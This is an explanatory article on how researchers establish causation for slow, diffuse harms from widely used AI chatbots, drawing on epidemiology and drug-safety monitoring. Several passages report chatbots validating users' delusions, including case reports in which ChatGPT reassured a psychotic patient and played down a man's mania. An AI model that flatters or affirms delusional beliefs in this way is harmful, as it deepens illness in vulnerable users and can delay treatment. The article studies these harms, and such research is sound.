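# Establishing causation for slow, diffuse harms from widely used AI systems

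## Why slow, widespread harms are hard to trace to a cause

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems entered daily life within a few years, and people blame them for a wide range of harms. Some harms are sudden and easy to connect to a system, as when a driverless car hits a cyclist. Others, if they are real, build up over months or years, are spread thinly across many people, and look like conditions that were common before anyone used AI. Establishing causation for these slow, diffuse harms means working out how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Researchers borrow most of their tools for this from epidemiology, the study of who falls ill in a population and why. Courts face a related question when one person sues.

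Three suspected harms recur in the research:

- **Worsening mental health** includes depression, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and AI-associated psychosis. That last term is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms such as delusions that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use.
- **Deskilling** is the loss of an ability a person once had, as a result of leaving the task to a machine. A programmer who can no longer find a bug unaided is an example.
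- **Belief drift** is gradual change in what people believe through repeated contact with AI output.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, class all three as longitudinal effects, which grow or emerge as the interaction continues. They also point to precedents in older technology, such as the decline in people's sense of direction with the use of satellite navigation.

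### Cause as a comparison

The idea of cause behind this research goes back to the philosopher David Hume. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) cites his definition of a cause as something that comes before its effect and without which the effect would never have happened. Saying that a year of chatbot use caused a woman's depression therefore means that she would not have become depressed without the chatbot. Testing this directly would require comparing her year with the chatbot to the same year without it, which never took place.

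Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this into symbols. Let $u$ be a person, $t$ an exposure (a year of daily chatbot use, say) and $c$ the condition to compare it with. Each person has two potential outcomes: $Y_t(u)$, here a score on a depression questionnaire after the year of use, and $Y_c(u)$, the score the same person would have had at the same moment under $c$. The causal effect is the difference:

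$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Suppose the woman scores 14, where higher is worse. If she would have scored 9 without the chatbot, it raised her score by 5 points. If she would have scored 14 anyway, it had no effect, and if she would have scored 18, it helped. Nobody can tell which is true, because her score can't be observed both with and without the chatbot. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

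The answer also depends on $c$, the alternative used for comparison. The same hour with a chatbot may harm a person compared with an hour with a friend, but help them compared with an hour of lying awake.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off sees both outcomes in turn and reasonably concludes that the switch controls the light. This reasoning holds only if the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one, but when harm accumulates, earlier exposure affects later results. For example, a radiologist who has read scans with AI help for three years cannot go back and spend those years reading them alone.

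The other way is to give up on the individual and compare averages. The average causal effect is

$$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over a population. People who had the exposure supply an estimate of the first term and people who did not supply an estimate of the second. This works if the two groups would have fared alike under the same conditions. It answers the question that matters most for public health, which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in a passage that *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* quotes, called the decisive one: whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurs.

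Assigning an exposure at random is the surest way to make the groups alike. But researchers cannot knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for US judges. They can test products that promise benefits, and have run randomised trials of chatbots just as they do of new drugs. However, the controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted between three and twelve weeks. Many other experiments cover a single task over a short time, which Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare, in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. Most evidence about years of use will therefore have to come from people who chose how much AI to use, and people who choose differently tend to differ in other ways too.

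### Comparing risks, and what distorts the comparison

For a condition that a person either has or does not have, epidemiologists compare risks. Suppose that in one year 4 in 100 adults who never use a chatbot become depressed, and 6 in 100 daily users do. The background rate, the risk without the exposure, is 4 percent. The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. The risk difference is 6 minus 4, or two more cases for every 100 users. A relative risk of 1 means that the groups have the same risk, and one below 1 would mean less depression among users, as one might expect if chatbots comforted lonely people.

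It helps to know both the relative risk and the absolute increase in cases, because a relative risk of 1.5 for a disease that affects 4 people in 100,000 adds only two cases per 100,000. Skills and beliefs mostly vary by degree, so researchers studying deskilling and belief drift usually compare average scores instead of counting cases.

A difference between users and non-users is only an association. It may be due to confounding, which occurs when something else affects both exposure and outcome. For example, loneliness may drive people to chatbots and also make them depressed. Green and colleagues work through an invented study in which drinkers develop emphysema, a lung disease, twice as often as non-drinkers (6.9 percent against 3.4). About 80 percent of the drinkers smoke, compared with only 24 percent of the non-drinkers. The emphysema rate is 8.1 percent among smokers and about 2 percent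 among non-smokers, whether or not they drink, so the apparent effect of alcohol disappears once the researchers split the sample by smoking. They can do this only because they recorded who smoked, and loneliness is harder to record well and changes from month to month.

Reverse causation, in which the outcome or its early stages lead to the exposure, is a separate problem. For example, a teenager whose mood is already sinking might start talking to a chatbot at night and be diagnosed with depression six months later. The records would show the chatbot use first. Parikh and colleagues outline a study of chatbot use and depression among 13- to 17-year-olds that would exclude anyone with an earlier diagnosis, but they warn that teenagers prone to depression may still be the ones who seek out chatbots. Similarly, if weaker programmers rely on AI more, it could look as though AI had weakened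 their skills.

A real effect can also go unnoticed because of latency, the time between the start of exposure and when anyone can detect the harm. An engineer who stops checking calculations by hand in 2024 may not discover that they have lost the skill until the software fails in 2029.

Even a sound finding about a group doesn't establish what caused harm to any one person in it. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a given harm at all, such as whether chatbot use can cause psychosis. Specific causation is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. Green and colleagues write that epidemiology addresses only general causation, though courts have developed ways to argue from group data to an individual plaintiff.

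### Harms with and without a signature

Tracing a cause is much easier when hardly anyone gets the disease without the exposure. One example is mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. Asbestos fibres cause most cases, according to *Mesothelioma* (Lilis, 1986). Another is a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Because so few unexposed people get these diseases, even a modest number of cases among exposed people stands out. Once it is clear that the exposure can cause the disease, there is little doubt that it caused a particular exposed person's case.

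Lawyers call a disease that never occurs without a given exposure a signature disease. Few diseases strictly meet this definition. Green and colleagues give two examples, the vaginal cancer linked to DES and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that asbestos causes by definition. The lawyer Schachtman (2026), in *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual*, objects that the cancer occasionally occurs in young women who were not exposed to DES. Schachtman also says research on inherited mutations has discredited the view that mesothelioma is a signature disease, and notes that doctors often cannot tell asbestosis from other scarring of the lungs. These objections seem right, but diseases still differ in how often they occur without the exposure, and the lower that background rate, the easier it is to trace the disease to its cause.

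A disease that rarely occurs without a particular exposure can be traced to it even after a very long delay. *Latent period for malignant mesothelioma of occupational origin* (1992) analysed 1,105 cases that met strict criteria for diagnosis and asbestos exposure. In 96 percent of them, at least 20 years had passed since the first exposure, and the estimated median was at least 32 years. Researchers could still link the cancer to asbestos because it was so unusual. Doctors who did not recognise it slowed the discovery by writing other causes on death certificates.

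Depression carries no physical mark that identifies its cause. Gold (2010), in *The More We Know*, explains that this was a general difficulty with toxic substances, because the diseases provided "no physical evidence of the inducing agent" and also occurred in people with no known exposure. Both points apply to the suspected harms of AI. Höfler notes that almost all mental disorders arise from a mixture of genetic and environmental causes.

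It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's delusion, even though the conversation may survive as a record. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 real-world reports of harm and recorded the chatbot as validating the delusion in almost half of the cases. That is a reason for concern about what the chatbots wrote, but it does not establish whether these people would have become ill without them. Isolation, a plausible cause of both chatbot use and distress, was common in the reports. Raters also agreed only moderately on whether an account described a delusion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

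The other two harms, lost skills and changed opinions, usually don't even have a diagnosis to count. People also lose skills through age and lack of practice, and they also change their minds because of news, friends and elections. Mitchell and colleagues add that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

### A small effect on a billion people

An effect too small to see in any individual can still do a great deal of harm. If 10 percent of one billion users would develop a condition without AI, there would be 100 million cases. If AI use raised that risk to 10.5 percent, a relative risk of 1.05, five million more people would develop the condition.

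But those five million make up only one in 21 of the users who have the condition. The other 20 would have had it anyway, and a doctor cannot tell from the symptoms which patient would not have.

A relative risk of 1.05 is also very hard to detect. By the standard formula, a randomised trial would need roughly 58,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in risk from 10 to 10.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. It would also have to keep one group using AI and the other away from it until the latency period had passed.

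Observational studies can be far larger than that, but a larger sample doesn't remove confounding. Suppose loneliness doubles the risk of the condition, and 25 percent of users are lonely compared with 19 percent of non-users. The relative risk for users would then be 1.25 divided by 1.19, or about 1.05, even if AI had no effect. If the two percentages were reversed, a real relative risk of 1.05 would not show up in the data. For smoking and lung cancer, the relative risk is about 10, which means that about nine in ten cases among smokers are due to smoking. Green and colleagues find it extremely difficult to imagine a bias or confounder large enough to account for a relative risk that high.

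The average may also hide large differences in risk between users. Suppose that one user in ten is vulnerable and faces a 50 percent higher risk, while the other nine face no added risk. The relative risk over all users is still 1.05 and the total is still five million extra cases, but AI accounts for one in three cases among the vulnerable users. The total may also hide benefits. If chatbots caused eight million cases and prevented three million, the net increase would again be five million, and a study that compared only totals could not distinguish this from five million cases caused and none prevented.

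### Four years of exposure

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so as of December 2026 no one has used a modern chatbot for much more than four years, and many users have had far less exposure. In the 1992 review of mesothelioma, 99 percent of cases had a latency of more than 15 years, so a study that followed asbestos workers for only four years after their first exposure would have found almost no cases. Psychological harms may well appear sooner than cancers. But nobody yet knows the latency of most suspected AI harms, so a study that finds no effect today is much weaker evidence against slow harms than against quick ones.

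The exposure has also changed over those four years, because companies keep replacing the models behind their chatbots. Parikh and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to studying long-term use. Someone who started in 2022 and never switched services has still used a series of quite different systems.

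## Measuring exposure to AI

Researchers must determine who was exposed to AI, and how much, before they can compare exposed and unexposed people. Exposure means a person's contact with AI, described by its amount, duration and purpose and by the system involved. It is harder to measure than exposure to a chemical, partly because people can encounter AI without using it.

### Personal and ambient exposure

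Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution, which distinguishes the smoke in a city's air from the amount a particular resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI comes from using a system directly. Ambient exposure comes from other people, institutions or media that use AI, whether or not the person does. For example, a man who has never opened a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked him as less urgent, and an insurer's AI may then decide his claim. Unlike smoke, ambient exposure to AI isn't tied to a place, and one update to a model can change it for millions of people wherever they live.

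The two kinds overlap. For example, someone may choose to scroll through health advice while an algorithm picks which advice they see.

Parikh and colleagues describe an individual's exposure along five dimensions:

- access, which includes devices, an internet connection and the skill to use them
- the tools a person uses
- intensity, meaning how often and how long the person uses them, and whether use is rising or falling
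- purpose, such as schoolwork, health advice or emotional support
- dependency, or how far the person relies on AI

Three more dimensions are institutional: the law, the platform's rules (such as its safety filters) and the properties of the model, such as its training data and how often the company updates it. Two chatbots that look identical on the screen can therefore be quite different exposures.

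Dependency may be the hardest of these to measure, because researchers don't agree on what it is. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* sorted studies of "problematic AI use" into three strands: compulsive use, reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. A programmer who can't work without an assistant and a teenager who can't sleep without talking to a companion chatbot might both count as dependent, but they would be at risk of different harms.

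### Dose and purpose

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines the dose of a toxic substance as the amount that has entered the body, which reflects both the size and the duration of the exposure. A chatbot leaves nothing in the body to measure, so researchers count hours, days of use, messages or words instead. These measures can lead to different conclusions about how exposed the same people are.

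Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps between January and September 2025 in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*. Their unit of analysis was one person's use of one app on one day. In 62 percent of these units, the young person used the app as a tool, for example to solve a maths problem, while 15 percent involved sexual role-play. But word counts were highest in units involving violence, followed by those involving sexual role-play. A study that measured exposure in days of use would therefore give a quick homework question the same weight as a long role-play.

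A larger dose may not do more harm, either. Parikh and colleagues stress that AI, unlike air pollution, can improve health as well as damage it, and that moderate use might help while extreme use harms. Suppose that 5 percent of non-users become depressed, 4 percent of moderate users and 8 percent of heavy users. If three-quarters of users are moderate, the risk among all users is

$$0.75 \times 4\% + 0.25 \times 8\% = 5\%$$

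The overall risk among users is the same as among non-users, so a study that only asked people whether they used AI would find a relative risk of 1 and miss both the benefit and the harm.

Differences in purpose can hide effects in the same way. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, surveyed 3,283 university students in China and found no association between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. Frequent users rated their own competence with AI more highly, which was associated with fewer symptoms, but they also felt more anxious when they couldn't use it, which was associated with more. This single survey doesn't establish causation, but it suggests that asking only about frequency can miss these opposing associations.

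### What surveys have measured so far

Parikh and colleagues illustrate their framework with a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults, which the research organisation NORC carried out in 2025. In it, 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73 percent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Black adults reported the most health-related use (30 percent, against 16 percent of White and 9 percent of Hispanic adults), though some of these groups were small. So any benefit or harm from AI health advice would probably reach Black adults first.

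The survey did not measure health outcomes. According to Parikh and colleagues, no existing nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Researchers can tell who uses AI, but not whether users fare better or worse than otherwise similar people who don't use it. Platform records can't fill this gap because they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these records to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

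Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people about their AI use and scored their depressive symptoms on a standard questionnaire. Respondents had opted in to online panels, so they were not a random sample, although the researchers weighted the data to match the US population. A single question measured intensity of use, with answers from "never" to "multiple times a day". The researchers also asked about purpose and found that personal use was associated with depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Better data may come from the *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire*, which the US National Center for Health Statistics filed in June 2026. It includes questions about using chatbots for emotional support, an anxiety scale, and questions about suicidal thoughts.

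Small changes in survey wording also make it hard to follow exposure over time. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent of US adults said they use AI chatbots. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the old question but could truthfully say no to the new one.

### Four places for AI in a causal model

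AI is not always the suspected cause in a study. Parikh and colleagues set out four roles it can play:

- **Exposure:** a teenager talks to a companion chatbot every day, and researchers want to know whether this affects the teenager's mood.
- **Confounder:** researchers study social media and depression, but an algorithm that selects what people see influences both how they use social media and how they feel.
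- **Mediator**, a step on the path from cause to effect: richer people can pay for better AI tools, get better health information from them and make better decisions as a result.
- **Effect modifier**, something that makes another effect stronger or weaker: AI support might reduce the number of extra mistakes that inexperienced doctors make.

The last two are still hypotheses, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. But the role matters for the analysis, because researchers normally adjust for a confounder, while adjusting for a mediator would remove part of the effect they set out to measure. In a study of income and health, for example, comparing only people with equally good AI tools would hide whatever advantage the rich gain from having better ones.

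### A product that changes, and differs for each user

Holland's notation, $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome of person $u$ under exposure $t$, rests on the assumptions that $t$ means the same thing for everybody and that a person's outcome depends only on their own exposure. Statisticians call these together the stable unit treatment value assumption, and Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both.

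When a company replaces its model partway through a study, "daily use of ChatGPT" describes a different exposure, and people may also start to use the product differently. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages from a three-week experiment that randomly assigned people to a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Those given the flattering one turned to it more for judgments and decisions on personal matters. If a company made its chatbot more agreeable halfway through a study, the amount and kind of exposure might both change without any user deciding to change them.

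People's use of AI also changes over time, so measuring it only at the start of a study isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues collected the chat histories of 52 people, covering December 2022 to August 2026, and found that the number of messages a person sent roughly doubled each year. At that rate, a person classed as a moderate user at the start of a three-year study would be sending about eight times as many messages by the end.

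Even at a single moment, no two users have quite the same exposure, because a chatbot adapts to what each person writes. Companies can increase these differences by personalising the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalising language models over time, found that how far participants took up the model's advice depended on their experimental condition.

When an exposure comes in several versions, a study estimates the average effect across the mix of versions among its participants. Suppose that using a chatbot for homework has no effect on a depression score, while using it for companionship raises the score by 4 points. If one user in ten uses it for companionship, the average effect is 0.4 points. If that share later doubles, the average effect becomes 0.8 points, even though neither kind of use has become more harmful. Two careful studies could therefore disagree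 only because their participants used the chatbot for different purposes.

### When exposure reaches non-users

Interference occurs when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, so the comparison group is affected too. Parikh and colleagues give the example of social media, where one person's interactions with an AI system can change what the algorithm shows that person's friends. Interference can also happen offline. For example, a girl who never uses a chatbot may be lonelier because her classmates now confide in theirs.

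Suppose that without AI, 5 percent of pupils at a school would become depressed. Half the pupils start using chatbots, and the risk rises to 10 percent among users and 6 percent among the rest. Users' risk has doubled, but researchers who compare the two groups find a relative risk of 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7. The total effect on users is 5 percentage points, made up of a direct effect of 4 points from their own use and an indirect effect of 1 point from being surrounded by other users. The comparison captures only the direct effect, so the researchers would conclude that chatbots caused two extra cases per 100 pupils, when the true figure is three.

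Interference can also make AI look worse than it is. If non-users benefit indirectly, for example because their doctors make fewer mistakes with AI support, the comparison group becomes healthier and users look worse by comparison.

One remedy is to compare whole schools, towns or countries that use more or less AI, since most indirect effects then stay within each group. But there are far fewer schools than pupils to compare, and schools that differ in their use of AI tend to differ in other ways.

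Ambient exposure is also hard to record. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked about 2.5 million page visits by 900 US adults in March 2025. About six in ten of the adults came across an AI-written summary in their search results. The tracking missed mobile apps, work computers and personalised social media feeds. These feeds are among the main sources of ambient exposure that Parikh and colleagues describe.

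### What errors in recording do to a result

Misclassification means putting people in the wrong exposure group. If the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, they usually make a real effect look smaller. Take 1,000 people, half of them exposed, with a risk of 10 percent among the exposed and 5 percent among the unexposed. The true relative risk is 2.0. Now suppose that researchers put 20 percent of each group in the wrong one:

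- The group recorded as exposed contains 400 exposed people, of whom 40 fall ill, and 100 unexposed people, of whom 5 do. That makes 45 cases in 500, or 9 percent.
- The group recorded as unexposed contains 400 unexposed people, with 20 cases, and 100 exposed people, with 10. That makes 30 cases in 500, or 6 percent.

The researchers would report a relative risk of 1.5, and recruiting more people would not bring it back to 2.0.

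Errors in recording exposure make small effects much harder to detect. With the same error rate, a real increase in risk from 10 to 10.5 percent would look like an increase from 10.1 to 10.4 percent. Detecting the smaller difference would take roughly 160,000 people in each group, compared with 58,000 if researchers recorded everyone's exposure correctly.

Errors related to the outcome can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 10 percent of people become depressed whether or not they use chatbots heavily, but 20 percent of the depressed light users, looking back for an explanation, describe their use as heavy. If everyone else reports accurately, the measured relative risk will be about 1.4. Errors can also run the other way, and *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use*, a study of students in Pakistan, gives the example of a student who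 understates time online and overstates exam marks.

The choice of measure can determine whether researchers find an association. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* tracked the phones of 495 adolescents and also asked them about their social media use. Anxious and depressive symptoms were very weakly associated with the use that adolescents reported for the past year, and were not associated with the use that their phones recorded.

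### Self-reports, logs and donated chats

Surveys are cheap and are the only method that covers non-users as easily as users, but their accuracy depends on the question. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) compared what 49,934 Facebook users said about their use with the company's records. Even the best question had a correlation of only 0.42 with actual use, where 1 would be a perfect match. People overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited. Teenagers and heavy users, the groups that most concern people who study harm, were more likely to misreport their time.

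People seem to misjudge their AI use as well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47 percent. People may be even worse at describing what they use it for. Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent one. They tended to overlook how often they asked AI to tell them what to think or do. Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the software applied them when sorting their messages, which could explain some of the mismatch, although 92 percent agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

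Phone and browser logs don't depend on memory, but they are incomplete. The browsing study described in PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* covered more than 14 million website visits, and AI accounted for less than 1 percent of most people's browsing. It recorded only the Chrome browser, so someone who used chatbots only in a phone app would have looked like a non-user. Maheux and colleagues did capture phone apps, through a keyboard that parents had installed on their children's devices. But they could not see the chatbots' replies, and they left out chatbots built into apps such as Snapchat. A day without data could mean that the child had not used AI or had switched keyboards. Eight users were listed as one year old, presumably because a parent had entered the wrong birth date or used the device themselves.

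Donated chat histories are the most detailed of the three. People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of their data, which they can give to researchers. The ChatGPT files collected for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) contain both sides of the conversation, the time of each message and the model that answered, so researchers can tell which version of the product a person was using on a given day. Survey respondents can't be expected to remember this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from users of four services and found that the files differ in format and detail between companies. A history from one service also omits the person's activity on other services.

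It is less clear how closely donors resemble other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 237 of 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI shared their chats. Long-term users and single people were more likely to share, while the most intense users and those with higher well-being were less likely. But *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports almost identical use among people who did and did not donate their ChatGPT histories, with a median of about 0.25 conversations a day in both groups. That comparison included only established ChatGPT users taking part in research, so it is weaker evidence about the general public. Companies have fuller records than any of these studies, but they rarely let outsiders use them.

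Since each method is weak where another is strong, the obvious course is to combine them. Researchers can survey a large sample and check the answers of a small part of it against logs or chat histories. In the example above, such a check would reveal that 80 percent of the people recorded as exposed really were, and 20 percent of those recorded as unexposed. If $a$ is the true risk among the exposed and $b$ the true risk among the unexposed, then

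$$0.8a + 0.2b = 9\%, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 6\%$$

Solving these gives $a = 10\%$ and $b = 5\%$, which recovers the relative risk of 2.0. This works only if the people in the small sample misreport their use in the same way as everyone else, which is doubtful because they are volunteers willing to hand over their private chats.

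## Case reports and the methods of drug safety monitoring

Surveys and chat histories are most useful once researchers know which harm to look for. The first clue that a drug is harmful is often a doctor's report that a patient fell ill after taking it. Trials before approval generally include no more than 3,000 people, as Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, so they can miss rare harms. Regulators therefore collect reports for as long as a drug is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Researchers and doctors have begun to apply its methods to chatbots, which did not have to pass a trial before release.

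### From one report to a signal

A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm from a drug that someone sends in on their own initiative. Doctors, patients and relatives can all send one. They don't have to prove that the drug was responsible, because the aim is to collect suspicions early.

Analysts then search the collected reports for drugs and symptoms that appear together more often than expected. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, say reviewers should next check whether doctors already know about the reaction, and read the individual reports to see how complete they are and whether the cases resemble each other. If the link still looks plausible, it becomes a signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a possible causal link and calls for proper study. A signal typically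 requires more than one case, according to *Clinical assessment*, a guide from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the World Health Organization's partner in drug monitoring.

### Judging a single case

To judge whether a drug caused one patient's symptoms, reviewers look at the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) or started again (rechallenge). The reasoning is the same as with Holland's light switch. If a rash fades whenever a patient stops a drug and returns whenever they restart it, the drug probably causes the rash, provided nothing else changed at the same times.

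Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, describe the two most common ways of reaching a verdict. In the WHO-UMC system, an expert weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories. Two of these are for cases with too little information. The other four are:

- **Certain:** the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping makes sense. The event must also be a clearly defined medical phenomenon and, if necessary, must have returned after a restart.
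- **Probable:** the timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping is reasonable.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.

Few cases qualify as certain. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate pairs of drugs and events from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The experts rated none of the first 325 pairs as certain. The researchers then added cases in which symptoms had returned after the patient restarted the drug, which brought the number rated certain to five out of 337. Only 0.4 percent of the FDA's 2024 reports recorded such a return.

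The other method, the Naranjo score, uses ten fixed questions. A case gains two points if the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, one if they improved when the patient stopped, and two if they came back after a restart. It loses one point if something else could have caused them and gains two if nothing else could. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

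Two of the ten questions make little sense for a chatbot: whether the patient had a toxic concentration of the drug in their blood, and whether a placebo brought the symptoms back. Without those points, a case with any plausible alternative cause can score at most 8, which is too low to count as definite.

Even for drugs, experts don't agree on how to judge whether the drug caused the harm in a single case. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a 2008 review that found 34 methods for doing this.

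### A relapse with several explanations

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed clinical accounts of AI-associated psychosis. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but added that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". During another sleepless night she became convinced that she could reach him, and the chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy.

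A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. Doctors treated her with antipsychotic drugs, and after seven days she went home free of delusions. Three months later, after more long conversations with ChatGPT, the delusions came back and she spent another three days in hospital.

At first sight, this looks like a successful dechallenge and rechallenge. But several other things changed along with her chatbot use:

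| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Heavy use of GPT-4o | Use not reported | Heavy use of GPT-5 |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered off | Restarted |
| Sleep | Very little | Sleep medication as needed | Too little, after air travel |

Stimulants and lack of sleep are both recognised risk factors for psychosis, and both were present before each episode. She was also not taking an antipsychotic on either occasion. The relapse is therefore consistent with the chatbot having made her ill, but also with it having played no part. Her recovery is equally ambiguous, because the doctors gave her an antipsychotic and paused the stimulant at the same time. To learn more from a restart, they would have had to keep her sleep and medication constant and change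 only her chatbot use, but no doctor could ethically risk causing another psychosis.

The chatbot had changed too. The woman found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental.

Her Naranjo score depends on how much weight a reviewer gives to these complications. A reviewer who takes the story at face value could give two points for the timing, one for the recovery, two for the relapse and one for objective evidence of the delusions, then subtract one for the other possible causes. The total would be 5, which makes the chatbot a "probable" cause. A reviewer who considers the recovery and relapse uninformative would give no points for either, which leaves 2, or "possible". The timing is also open to doubt, because she was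 already looking for a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find" when she began using the chatbot. Without the two points for timing as well, the score falls to 0, or "doubtful". Under the WHO-UMC system the case is "possible", because other explanations are plausible.

The chat logs are better evidence than a reviewer of drug reports usually has. Pierre and colleagues conclude from them that the chatbot helped to form the first delusions and was not merely their subject, as a television or radio often is. That conclusion seems sound for the content of the woman's beliefs. It is less clear whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot, since she was taking stimulants and had gone two nights without sleep.

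The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes three possible relationships between heavy chatbot use and mental illness in an article from UCSF (2026), the university where she was treated. Heavy use may be a symptom, just as one of Sarma's patients takes many showers when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make an illness that would have developed anyway start earlier or become more severe.

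Later case reports leave the same uncertainty. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, but the man turned down an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. A chatbot may therefore do harm by delaying treatment even if it did not contribute to the onset of the illness.

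*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports a case in which the exposure clearly came first. The patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months before she went to hospital. Some of the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had cold symptoms, a low fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, so a physical illness was another possible explanation.

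For slower harms, doctors may learn even less from stopping and restarting the software. A lost skill may come back slowly or not at all, so a failure to improve after stopping would not rule out the software as the cause.

### Comparing shares of reports

With many reports, analysts can look for patterns that no single case would reveal. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares how large a share of the reports about one product mention a particular event with the share among reports about other products:

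$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports that link the product to the event, $b$ is the number of other reports about the product, and $c$ and $d$ are the same two counts for all other products.

Suppose a regulator's database of chatbot complaints holds 200 reports about one chatbot and 2,000 about all the others. Thirty of the 200 reports (15 percent) and 100 of the 2,000 (5 percent) mention delusions, so the PRR is 3.0. Cutroneo and colleagues give a common set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a test of whether chance could explain the difference) of at least 4. The example meets all three, with a chi-square of about 31.

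The PRR calculation does not include the number of people who use each product, so a PRR of 3.0 does not mean that users of this chatbot are three times as likely to become delusional. If the chatbot has one million users, 30 reports amount to 30 per million, but with 100 million users they amount to 0.3 per million. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If 400 more users reported billing errors, only 30 of the chatbot's 600 reports, or 5 percent, would concern delusions, and the PRR would fall to 1.0 without any change in users' health.

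Publicity can instead raise the ratio. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the chatbot and 30 more families report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The count is then 60 out of 230, and the PRR rises to 5.2. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, list media coverage and lawsuits among the influences on drug reports. They also describe a false alarm about statins, which lower cholesterol. Reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, were disproportionately common among people taking statins, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no added risk.

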